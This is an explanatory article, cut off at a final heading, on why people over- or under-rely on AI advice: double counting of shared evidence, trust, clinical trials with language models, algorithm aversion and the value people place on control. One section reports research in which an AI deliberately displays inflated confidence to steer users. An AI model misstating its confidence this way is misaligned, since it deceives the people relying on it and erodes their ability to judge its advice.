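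If the estimates are right, the two errors partly offset each other. With weights of 0.26 and 0.88, the radiologist with the faint shadow moves from 25% to about 34%, not to 50%. Persuading her to give the AI full weight, without explaining that its answer reflected the same shadow, would take her to 53%. Training programmes that aim to raise doctors' trust in AI could therefore make their judgments less accurate. The experiment doesn't establish why radiologists gave the AI so little weight, though overconfidence in their own judgment is one possible reason.

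### When the person, the AI or the pair does best

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of double counting. It treats the evidence about a case as a large pool of clues. The person and the AI each have some of them, and the *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The overlap might be high if the AI reads the same X-ray as the radiologist, but it would be low if the AI analyses a blood sample she has never seen.

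The theory concerns numerical estimates, such as a patient's blood pressure next week, and scores them by their squared error. Let H be the precision of the person's evidence, A the precision of the AI's, and P the precision of what everybody knows beforehand. Precision is the inverse of the variance, so twice as many clues give twice the precision. The expected errors are

person alone: 1 / (P + H)

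AI alone: 1 / (P + A)

person with AI: 1 / (P + H + A) + 2 × overlap × A / (P + H + A)².

The last line is for a person who believes that the AI's evidence is entirely independent of hers. Its first term is her error if she is right, and the second is the error added if their evidence overlaps. If P, H and A all equal 1, the person and the AI each have an error of 0.50 alone. Using the AI lowers her error to 0.33 if their evidence doesn't overlap, but raises it to 0.56 if the AI has exactly the same evidence as she does.

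The next table shows which arrangement has the smallest error when P and H are both 1. A is the AI's skill, so an AI with A = 2 has twice as much evidence as the person.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | AI skill up to 2.6 | AI skill above 2.6 |
| 60% | AI skill up to 0.4 | AI skill from 0.4 to 1.2 | AI skill above 1.2 |
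| 90% | AI skill up to 1.0 | Never | AI skill above 1.0 |

When the person and the AI share little evidence, even a weak AI helps, and the two together do best until the AI is far better than the person. When they share more, a weak AI does harm and a strong one soon does better alone, so they should work together only within a narrow range of AI ability. When they share nearly all of their evidence, that range disappears. In the theory, all of this happens because the person counts the shared evidence twice. A person who allowed for the overlap would never do worse with the AI than either would alone.

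The theory also implies that the most accurate AI is not always the best adviser. By the formula, an AI with a skill of 1.2 and an overlap of 60% leaves the person with an error of 0.45, while a weaker AI with a skill of 0.8 and an overlap of 10% leaves her with an error of 0.38. Alex Moehring, one of the economists behind the radiology experiment, likewise says in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly weaker AI can be better for the team if it has learned from information the person lacks.

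Amin and colleagues conclude that, if people never get better at using AI, improving systems will eventually do better alone than with a person wherever there is any overlap. This assumes the overlap stays fixed as the AI improves. They show that the overlap would stay fixed if a better AI picked up more clues at random from the same pool. Giving the AI a new kind of scan or the patient's records would change the overlap.

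### Adding trust to the theory

A follow-up by several of the same researchers covers yes-or-no decisions and lets people give the AI too little weight as well as double-count it. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, use a trust parameter β, which is 1 for a person who gives the AI the weight she believes it deserves and lower for one who discounts it. For a person who ignores the overlap completely, a weak AI can lower accuracy only if

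overlap > 1 − β/2.

At full trust, that means any overlap above 50%, and at a trust of 0.5, any overlap above 75%. Distrust therefore protects people from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know. It also makes them underuse a strong AI's advice, so the AI starts to outperform the pair sooner. The best level of trust depends on the AI and isn't always 1.

Kong and colleagues fitted the theory to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning before and after seeing an AI's response. The workers gave the AI only about 28% of the weight it deserved, but their accuracy still rose from 61% to 82%. With GPT-4o, they were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the model alone. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the workers and the model scored about the same, at 79.5% and 78.7%.

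When real workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated worker who correctly weighed the same information followed it 92% of the time and scored 87.7%. For Llama, the simulated worker did slightly worse than the real ones. The simulation used only the worker's confidence and the model's accuracy on the question, whereas real workers could read Llama's response and judge whether it made sense.

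Riedl and Weidmann, who studied the same subjects and the same two models, found that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. This comparison depends heavily on how researchers score the AI. GPT-4o scored 71% in their analysis and 88.4% in this one, which kept only the cases where the model recommended a definite answer and so probably left out many of its failures.

The ChatBench data provide little evidence of double counting. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, which left little to count twice, and the data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap entirely. Most of the lost accuracy came from distrust. Workers recalling school physics may share fewer clues with a language model than a radiologist shares with software that reads the same image.

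The theory also does not fully explain the radiology experiment. In Kong and colleagues' version, an AI that is more accurate than the person should raise her average accuracy even if she double-counts all the information they share. But the radiologists' average accuracy did not improve with help from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. One possible reason is that the basic theory assumes half of all cases are positive, while most chest conditions are much rarer. The thresholds are best read as a rough guide to which factors matter, since a hospital could not rely on them to choose an arrangement.

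### Doctors using language models

A language model gives doctors diagnoses with written reasons instead of a single probability, and they can ask it questions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, became well known for finding that doctors using GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone.

The trial is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It had only 50 doctors, and *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, notes that the confidence interval for the benefit of GPT-4 ran from −4 to 8 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a modest harm to a modest benefit. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory, and the trial did not test why the doctors gained so little. They may have rejected good advice or prompted GPT-4 poorly.

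A second trial by the same group asked 92 doctors what to do next for a patient, a question that often has no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. But *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that access to GPT-4 did not automatically make doctors better than GPT-4 alone.

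Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better way of working together would help. They gave 70 doctors the cases from the 2024 trial, used the same scoring, and instructed GPT-4 to act like a colleague. The doctor and the model each analysed the case. The model then listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised both sets of diagnoses and invited discussion. One group of doctors saw the model's analysis first. The other group gave their own answers first and could then revise them.

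The most recent of these trials, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), had 46 doctors each answer 16 dermatology questions before and after seeing a model's answer. The researchers did not tell the doctors that some of the model's answers were wrong.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* | 74% | 76% | 92% |
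| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | 70.8% | 82.6% | 86.4% on the wider pool of questions |

The first row gives medians. The model's score in the last row is for the pool the researchers drew their questions from, so its score on the questions the doctors saw may be different.

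Doctors in the 2026 trials gained far more than those in 2024, and came much closer to the AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the remaining difference from the AI alone was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but the comparison is between two groups of doctors in different years, and doctors had more experience with language models by the second trial. The 75% "without AI" figure also comes from the first answers of doctors who then revised them with the AI, so some of their improvement might have come from looking at the case again.

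In the group where doctors answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12, as doctors sometimes replaced a good plan with a worse one. In the dermatology trial, adding quotations from the sources behind the model's answer made doctors more likely to adopt both right and wrong answers. GPT-4 alone outperformed the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study. Seeing a single diagnosis added 5.0 points to the radiologists' performance and seeing a ranked list added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

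Everett and colleagues also found a new way for a doctor and an AI to end up with the same evidence. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the model went first, and 48% of the time when the doctor did. The model had read the doctor's answers and was repeating them. A doctor who takes this agreement as confirmation counts her own opinion twice. Withholding her answers until the model has finished would prevent this, and she could still form a view before seeing the model's.

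None of these trials shows doctors with a language model clearly outperforming the model alone. The trials used written cases with the relevant facts already selected, which removes much of what a doctor can learn by examining a patient. In the radiology experiment, this kind of extra information improved radiologists' accuracy. On the other hand, three of the four trials used GPT-4, which dates from 2023. A doctor who gives a newer, more accurate model the same weight will ignore more correct advice.

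### Overstating the AI's confidence

If people give an AI too little weight, one remedy is to have it display more confidence than it has. Suppose someone has no idea which of two answers is right, and the AI has 70% confidence in one of them. If she gives the AI half the weight it deserves, she ends up 60% sure of that answer. If the AI displays 84% instead, half weight brings her to 70%, as sure as she would have been had she given the original 70% its full weight.

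Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four either-or tasks, such as naming the period of a painting or spotting sarcasm in a comment. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer on the same scale, and could then move their own. In a first round, they moved it only about half of the time. The researchers used these data to build a statistical model of how people respond to advice, and then searched for the exaggeration that would make people most accurate:

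displayed log-odds = α × true log-odds + β.

Here the odds are those of the answer the AI favours, and β is a constant boost, unrelated to the trust parameter above. The boost raises the AI's confidence without changing its answer, so even a weak preference looks fairly strong.

New participants then saw either the honest or the exaggerated confidence. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) reports that exaggeration raised participants' accuracy by about two to six percentage points, depending on the task. In a repeat of two of the tasks with British participants, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on photographs of cities. People gained most where the AI was most accurate.

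This works only because the AI was more accurate than the participants. It was right 78% to 90% of the time, compared with 64% to 73% for participants working alone. Exaggeration makes people more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones, so it could lower team accuracy if the person were more accurate than the AI. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, and none of the tasks needed an expert.

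Participants also never learned whether the AI had been right. A radiologist who sees a system report 90% confidence and be wrong a quarter of the time will eventually discount its reported confidence, perhaps by more than the system had exaggerated it. She would also have good reason to feel deceived. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say that it isn't yet suitable for practical use.

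Exaggeration also makes double counting worse. Suppose a radiologist and the AI are each 70% sure of a diagnosis because of the same shadow, in a group of patients where half have the condition. The correct answer is still 70%, because they both relied on the same evidence. If she counts the AI's answer as extra evidence at half weight, she reaches 78%. If the AI exaggerates its 70% to 84%, she reaches 84% at the same weight.

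## Why a few errors outweigh many correct outputs

The cry-wolf effect in baggage screening follows a long run of false alarms. Another explanation for unnecessary overrides, which applies to systems that rarely fail, is that supervisors judge a system by its few visible errors and so act as if it were less reliable than it is. To support this explanation, researchers have to show that people underestimate the system, that its errors are the reason, and that underestimating it changes what people do.

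### One error a day

Suppose a doctor handles 50 cases a day with software that is right 98% of the time. The software makes an average of one error a day, so after 20 working days she has seen about 980 correct outputs and 20 errors.

She may remember errors better than right outputs. If she remembers all 20 errors but only one in ten of the 980 right outputs, the software will seem to be right 83% of the time (98 / 118). To break even, she must be 49 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one (980 / 20), but from what she remembers, 4.9 times would seem to be enough. If she is ten times as likely, she could believe that she is improving the results while making them much worse.

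A reviewer with a perfect memory can still misjudge the software's accuracy if she learns the right answer only for an unrepresentative sample of cases. Say she learns it only when she disputes an output, which happens in 100 of the 1,000 cases, and the software was right in 85 of those 100. If she takes 85% as its general accuracy, she underestimates it. But 85% is its accuracy in the cases she disputes, so she should defer to it in most of them.

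She may also lose trust for good reasons. Suppose she initially thinks the software is equally likely to be 98% or 90% accurate. If its first output is wrong, the probability that it is 98% accurate falls from 50% to 17%, because software that is 90% accurate errs five times as often. Each right output is only slightly more likely from the more accurate software, so she needs 19 of them to get back to 50%. A perfect reasoner would therefore also lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. But she should not react this strongly after a month, when she has seen 1,000 outputs and one more error is almost no evidence of how accurate the software is.

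### Betting against a better forecaster

The best-known experiments on this subject are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants used business-school students' application files to forecast the class percentile each student had reached. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Participants first saw the results of 15 of their own forecasts, 15 of the model's, both or neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten students, which paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

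The human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's. In a second task, ranking US states by number of air passengers, they had 90–97% more. Across five experiments with 2,367 people, everyone would have done better on average by choosing the model. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues called this *algorithm aversion*.

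The name suggests that people came to think badly of the model. Participants in the first experiment also estimated how often each forecaster would land within five percentiles, and the bonuses show how often each did.

| Forecasts within five percentiles | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who had seen neither perform | 47% | 37% |
| Estimate by people who had seen both perform | 37% | 32% |
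| Actual | about 18% | about 14% |

Seeing the model's errors brought people's estimates closer to the truth, but they still thought it was twice as accurate as it was and rated it above themselves. In the air-passenger task, people underestimated the model, which is the more familiar result. Those who had seen both the model and a person perform thought the model was off by 6.5 ranks on average, when it was off by about 4.4.

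Beliefs about accuracy explain only part of the choice. When people said they were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Among participants in the larger air-passenger experiment who expected the model to make a greater number of perfect forecasts than they would, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had, a modest drop.

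These famous experiments provide limited evidence about rare errors because the model they used was often wrong. It missed a five-percentile target four times in five, and almost every result that participants saw was an error of some size. Participants also had to choose one forecaster for the whole round, whereas a radiologist in the AI-as-advisor arrangement can accept one output and reject the next, so a loss of confidence might affect only the cases she already doubts.

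### Errors that anyone could have avoided

An automated aid's errors can do more damage when they occur on tasks that people find easy. In two experiments on target detection, people worked with an aid that failed either only on difficult images or also on easy ones. When the aid failed on easy images, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult images, where they most needed its help, and their overall performance suffered. It made little difference whether the aid had missed a target or raised a false alarm.

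People who fail at easy cases usually fail at hard ones too, so it is sensible to doubt a colleague's reading of a subtle tumour if she has overlooked an obvious one. This inference is less safe with software, which may misread an image that any student could read and still do better than specialists on the rest. A supervisor who doesn't know this will take one absurd error as a reason to distrust the software on cases that have little in common with the one it misread.

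*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman) tested the same idea in four experiments. Participants were more averse to a model after it made blatant mistakes, which even people with limited expertise confidently recognise, than after it made mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. This held for a model that estimated quantities and for a language model that answered reasoning questions. Blatant mistakes also seemed to contribute to participants' aversion in a direct replication of an influential earlier study.

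As the title indicates, participants avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had made one. This makes it doubtful that people hold machines to a special standard. It also suggests that a developer could reduce unnecessary overrides by removing the errors that look foolish, even if the system's overall accuracy stayed the same. Supervisors would then trust the system more, but they would also correct fewer of its errors, because fewer would be easy to correct.

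### Twenty successes for one failure

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested how long a loss of trust lasts. In the experiment, 88 engineering students worked with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed each fault and offered to repair it, and the students could check the diagnosis against the system's readings before agreeing. For two of the four groups, the aid diagnosed 20 faults correctly, but for one of those two groups, it first misdiagnosed an additional fault.

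That early failure caused trust to fall sharply. Trust was still low after five correct diagnoses. It then recovered slowly but never reached the level of the other group, whose trust had risen in the meantime. Manzey and colleagues estimated that it takes about 20 successes to offset one failure.

A ratio of 20 to one is not in itself a sign of bias, particularly when the failure comes before people have any other experience of working with the aid. It looks like the imbalance that the theory predicts, but it is also almost exactly what the perfect reasoner in the earlier example needed. That match is partly luck, because about eight correct outputs would make up for the error if the doctor's alternative to a 98% system were a 70% one.

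The early failure also did some good. At the end of the session, the aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail accepted the error, compared with two of the 44 who had. Students who had seen an early failure had also checked 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify correct diagnoses, and they kept checking at this rate even as their trust recovered. The other students had checked 92.0%.

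In this task, students could check the aid's diagnosis against the readings, which clearly contradicted it when it was wrong. A student who doubted a correct diagnosis would find that the aid was right and accept its answer. But when a radiologist doubts an aid's judgment about an unclear shadow, a second look may not resolve the doubt. The same drop in trust can therefore reduce over-reliance in the capsule and add unnecessary overrides in the clinic.

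Trust ratings also do not reliably predict behaviour. When Chavaillaz and colleagues compared students with certified baggage screeners, the screeners' trust in the aid was unrelated to how often they followed it. Among students, trust was related to following the aid's alarms but not to relying on the aid when it gave no alarm. An experiment that measures only a fall in trust therefore does not show that people will override an aid more often.

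### Expecting machines to be perfect

The standard explanation for harsh reactions to machine errors is the *perfect automation schema*, the idea that people expect machines to be flawless and humans to be fallible. On this account, people trust an automated aid more than a human adviser at first, but lose more trust in the aid after an error and end up trusting it less. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that splits this attitude into high expectations of automation and an all-or-none belief that automation works either perfectly or not at all. The two were only weakly related, and only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust people lost after an error.

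People with such a belief might reject an imperfect system before it makes any errors. Starke and Baber (2020), in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, observed something like this when 36 people looked for financial fraud, first alone and then with a system that highlighted important information. Some participants were told that the system was 100% reliable, some 90%, and some 80%, while the rest were told nothing about its reliability.

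Only people who believed the system was 100% reliable followed it systematically. Their median score rose to 100%, and they took half as long. In the other groups, people with the system scored below its reliability, so someone who always followed a 90%-reliable system would have beaten the people who knew that figure. Memorable errors can't be the explanation, since being told a reliability below 100% was enough to stop people from following the system consistently. With only about nine people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit from being told 90% instead of 80%.

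Other research has found that people do respond to differences between imperfect systems. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on a system's advice when they had been told, or had seen, that it was more accurate. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who learned the false-alarm rate of a target-recognition system trusted it more than people who didn't, whether the rate was high or low, so disclosing errors can evidently increase trust as well as reduce it.

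*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments that challenge the schema most directly. Online participants assessed loan applications, simulated X-rays or containers at a chemical plant. Each made ten decisions with advice from an AI, conventional decision software or an experienced colleague, and was told that this adviser was more than 90% reliable. For half of the participants, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong, such as a full loan for somebody with no job and heavy debts.

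| Task | Average perceived reliability of all advisers | Trust in AI (0–100) | Trust in conventional software | Trust in colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 85% | 76 | 78 | 85 |
| X-rays | 77% | 66 | 70 | 83 |
| Chemical plant | 75% | 67 | 67 | 79 |

Participants trusted the human colleague more in every task, and an error did not reduce trust in the machines more than it reduced trust in the colleague. Rieger and colleagues called this an "imperfect automation schema". The preference reversed when participants imagined having their own loan application judged, where they preferred either machine to a human.

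The true reliability was 90% or 100%, so people did underestimate their advisers, as the theory says. But in the loan task, seeing an error lowered the estimate by less than four points, from 86% among people who had seen ten correct recommendations out of ten to 83% among those who had seen nine. The people who saw no error were already 14 points too low. The true effect may be even smaller, because the researchers excluded 77 people who had followed the wrong recommendation exactly, which left the more sceptical participants in the groups that saw an error.

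Earlier studies that supported the schema had not presented the human adviser as an expert. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, therefore compared an AI with an expert and a novice in another simulated X-ray task. Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. Whether people start out trusting an AI more than a human can therefore depend on who the human is. Trust fell when the advice became imperfect and recovered when it was perfect again, and people forgave all three advisers equally.

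Some of the apparent leniency towards humans in the 2015 experiments may be leniency towards oneself. People lost confidence in the model but mostly not in the human, and in four of the five experiments the human was the participant. In the fifth, people chose between the model and somebody else. Seeing the other person's forecasts did lower confidence in that person, though by less than half as much as seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model.

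People may also believe that a machine will repeat its mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from their errors. Telling people that an algorithm can learn made them less averse to it. Saying this about medical software that changes only when it is updated would be misleading, because doctors are right to expect such software to repeat an error until the next update.

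### When people prefer the algorithm

Many people initially prefer machine advice. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred algorithmic to human advice across a range of estimation and forecasting tasks. This is consistent with the 2015 experiments, in which people who hadn't seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in the human. People may welcome algorithms until they see them fail, which would explain both findings, but later research suggests that the task matters too.

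MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies on when people prefer AI to humans. People preferred AI when they considered it more capable and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual (an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations). Otherwise they preferred humans (−0.50). Patients may well want personal treatment, so a doctor's reluctance to follow an AI could reflect what she thinks medicine requires rather than the errors she has seen.

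*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a mild average aversion to AI among consumers (−0.21). The results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from −1.20 to +0.78. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion when people judged answers to economic questions that they were told came from either economists or chatbots. These studies mostly measure attitudes to AI in general and provide little evidence about how a supervisor responds after seeing the system make a mistake.

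The term "algorithm aversion" is also used too broadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports aversion rates of 45.1% among the American public and 44.4% in a sample from the military academy at West Point, but it counts every rejection of correct advice as aversion. This measures unnecessary overrides, and would include someone who likes algorithms but thought this particular answer was wrong.

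People probably also overrate a system that rarely fails. Those who learn odds from experience rather than from a description tend to give rare events too little weight, partly because a short run of cases often contains none. With the 98%-accurate software, any 20 consecutive outputs have a 67% chance of being error-free. If the doctor relies on her last 20 cases, she will usually think the software is perfect and rely on it too much. For a while after each error, she will think it is much worse than it is and override it too often. In the capsule experiment, trust likewise climbed while the aid kept succeeding and collapsed when it failed.

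### Showing people the results

If supervisors misjudge a system because they see too little of its record, showing them the record should help. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University tested this in a simulated quality-control job, deciding from pictures of vertical bars whether a product was faulty. Half of the products were faulty. The students worked alone and then with an aid that was either better or worse at the task than they were. Everyone saw the right answers during training, but only half of the students kept seeing them during the 200 decisions that counted. The accuracy figures below are approximations calculated from sensitivity (d′), assuming that misses and false alarms were equally common.

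| | Sensitivity (d′) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.79 | 81% |
| Better aid alone | 2.6 | 90% |
| Students with better aid, no feedback | 2.00 | 84% |
| Students with better aid, feedback | 2.48 | 89% |
| Weaker aid alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Students with weaker aid, no feedback | 1.60 | 79% |
| Students with weaker aid, feedback | 1.61 | 79% |

Feedback closed about four-fifths of the gap between the students and the better aid, even though it also exposed the aid's errors, about 20 in 200 cases. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing a machine err makes people avoid it. The 2015 experiments may have turned out differently because of what people saw. Here the aid was right nine times in ten, whereas the forecasting model in those experiments was nearly always off by some amount. The students also learned of their own errors each time they wrongly overrode the aid.

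Feedback led the students to follow the aid's advice more often, although their reported trust in it stayed the same on average. A hospital that judged such a programme by a trust survey would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

Routine screening rarely gives radiologists feedback like this, but a hospital could regularly give them test sets with known answers, much as airports test security screeners with projected images. The software's errors should be about as common in these sets as in practice, because radiologists who saw too many failures would learn to distrust it.

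Feedback did not help students with the weaker aid. They kept taking some of its advice and ended up less accurate than they had been alone. Overconfidence could explain why students neglected a good aid, but not why they followed a bad one. Their confidence in their own judgment also did not predict how they used either aid. They may have treated the task as teamwork and given weight to both their own judgment and the aid's advice, regardless of which was better.

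## The wish to be the one who decides

The Tel Aviv students gave weight to their own judgment whether the aid was better or worse than they were, so they may have just wanted a part in the decision. In-Mind ranks this kind of wish first among its explanations for unnecessary overrides. But wanting to decide can mean at least four things. A supervisor may value control for its own sake and accept worse results to keep it, or she may overrate what she adds. She may also feel obliged to contribute, because agreeing with a machine all day doesn't feel like doing her job, or she may fear that others will blame her.

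Duty and fear of blame are easy to confuse. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, distinguishes responsibility from accountability. Responsibility is a duty to complete a task, and people can take on that duty themselves. Accountability is an obligation to justify a decision to others. A radiologist whose readings nobody will audit has little blame to fear, but she may still feel responsible for them.

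Any of these motives could lead to the same override, but they predict different responses to a change in the working conditions.

| Motive | What should reduce unnecessary overrides if this is the cause |
|---|---|
| Control for its own sake | Making overrides costly to her; accurate information about her own ability would not be enough |
| Overrated contribution | Showing her how accurate she and the AI are |
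| Felt duty to contribute | Giving her other useful work, or telling her that approving a correct output counts as doing the job |
| Fear of blame | Assuring her that nobody will hold the decision against her |

### How much of the decision is hers

A company can make an inspector answerable for every item that leaves a factory and still leave her with almost no influence over which items do. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, call the duties she must answer for her *role responsibility*, and her actual contribution to the outcome her *causal responsibility*. They measure the second with information theory. If X is the person's choice and Y is the AI's output,

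causal responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X).

H(X) is the entropy of her choices, which is how uncertain they are to somebody who knows only how often she makes each one. A choice equally likely to go either way has an entropy of one bit, and a choice that never varies has none. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once you also know the AI's output. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty in her choices that the AI's output doesn't account for.

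Suppose an inspector rejects half of all items, and so does the AI.

| What the inspector does | Uncertainty before seeing the AI's output | Uncertainty after seeing it | Causal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts the AI's output | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| Overrides one output in ten, of either kind | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| Overrides one output in four, of either kind | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 81% |
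| Ignores the AI, and agrees with it half the time by chance | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 (100%) |

The measure rises quickly as an inspector departs from the AI's recommendations, so one who follows them nine times out of ten still has almost half of the causal responsibility. It doesn't depend on how good her choices are. She would score 100% if she tossed a coin for every item, and zero if she always did the opposite of what the AI recommended. A high score is a fault only if it exceeds what the best use of the AI would produce.

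### Weak classifiers with a strong system

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared people's scores with that optimum. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University used the height of a rectangle to judge whether a factory item was defective, while a red or green square showed a system's verdict. The task was hard for half of the students (a sensitivity, d′, of 1) and easier for the rest (2.3). Every student worked with both a weak system (d′ of 1) and a strong one (2.3). With each system, they judged 50 practice items and then 50 that counted, and they learned after every item whether they had been right.

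| Student and system | Optimal causal responsibility | Measured causal responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak system | 69% | 77% |
| Weak student, strong system | 12% | 46% |
| Strong student, weak system | 87% | 85% |
| Strong student, strong system | 47% | 60% |

Weak students working with the strong system should have deferred to it almost entirely, but they kept almost half of the influence for themselves. Their sensitivity with the system was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone. If misses and false alarms were equally common, they would get about 84% of items right with the system, compared with about 87% for the system alone and about 69% for the students alone. Strong students reached 2.6 with the strong system, which was better than either alone but below the 3.0 they could have reached.

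A second experiment gave 30 other students the hard version of the task and repeated the critical pairing. The optimum was again 12%, and the students scored 43%. The average evidence they required before contradicting the system implies that they overrode about 7% of its right outputs and 31% of its wrong ones. That made them 4.6 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, but the break-even ratio for this system is about 7. Optimal users would have overridden roughly one output in 60 instead of one in ten, and would have raised the system's accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point.

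The same experiment included a system that was just as sensitive but far too cautious, marking 99.6% of the defective items and 65% of the good ones. With this system, the optimum was 73% and the students scored 85%. They were right to intervene much more often, because the system's alarm threshold didn't suit the costs they faced.

Douer and Meyer conclude that weak students overestimated their own ability. They infer this mostly from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, which is how little the students adjusted to the system's verdict. A student who enjoyed deciding would also have adjusted too little. When asked directly, students in the second experiment rated the well-adjusted strong system's ability at 5.9 out of 7, their own ability at 4.1, and their own contribution with that system at only 2.3. They evidently knew that the system was better, though they may not have known by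 how much.

The instructions could also explain the overrides. The researchers told the students that the factory was thinking of buying one of the two systems, and that their job was to rate and compare them. Someone evaluating a system has a reason to keep testing its answers against her own. Points improved a student's chance in a prize draw worth about $29, so an occasional unnecessary override cost very little.

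### The price of keeping control

Economists can test more directly whether people value control for its own sake by making them pay for it. In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), participants chose between two coloured shapes, one of which would win them £10. In a separate block, the wrong shape would lose them £10. The results were random, so nobody could do better than 50%. After 120 choices with feedback, participants faced 120 more, and before each one they could hand the choice to an algorithm. The screen showed the algorithm's success rate and fee. Half of the algorithms would have left participants better off on average than choosing for themselves.

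The 50 people in the analysis chose for themselves in 47% of the cases where delegating would have won them more, and in 48% of those where it would have cut their losses. They delegated when they should have chosen for themselves only about 5% of the time. In the winning block, their own choices were worth £5 on average, but an algorithm had to be worth £8.15 before they were as likely to delegate as not. The difference of £3.15 is the *control premium*, the amount people will give up to keep a decision. In the losing block it was £4.18. Across all choices, participants ended up about 70p per choice worse off than they could have been.

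Overconfidence explains only a small part of this. Participants estimated that they picked the right shape 57% of the time. When the researchers adjusted for each person's estimate, the premium fell to £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Owens and colleagues, in which people could bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Based on how likely they thought each answer was to be right, they should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time.

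Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues go further and argue that participants knew they were losing money, because on average they estimated correctly how often they had made the right decision about delegating. That doesn't quite follow, because a participant can know that she gets a quarter of these decisions wrong without knowing which ones they are or that nearly all of her mistakes come from keeping control. Somebody who had found no pattern in 120 pairs of shapes might also well doubt that an algorithm could be right about them 90% of the time, whatever the screen displayed.

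The larger difficulty is applying the result to a supervisor. These participants had to give up the decision altogether, before they knew what the algorithm would choose. In the AI-as-advisor arrangement, a radiologist sees the output and keeps the final decision whether or not she agrees, so she gives up no formal control by accepting a correct answer. The control premium can explain her unnecessary overrides only if agreeing feels to her like giving up control. That is plausible, but an experiment on delegation doesn't test it.

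### Reluctance to hand over to a human

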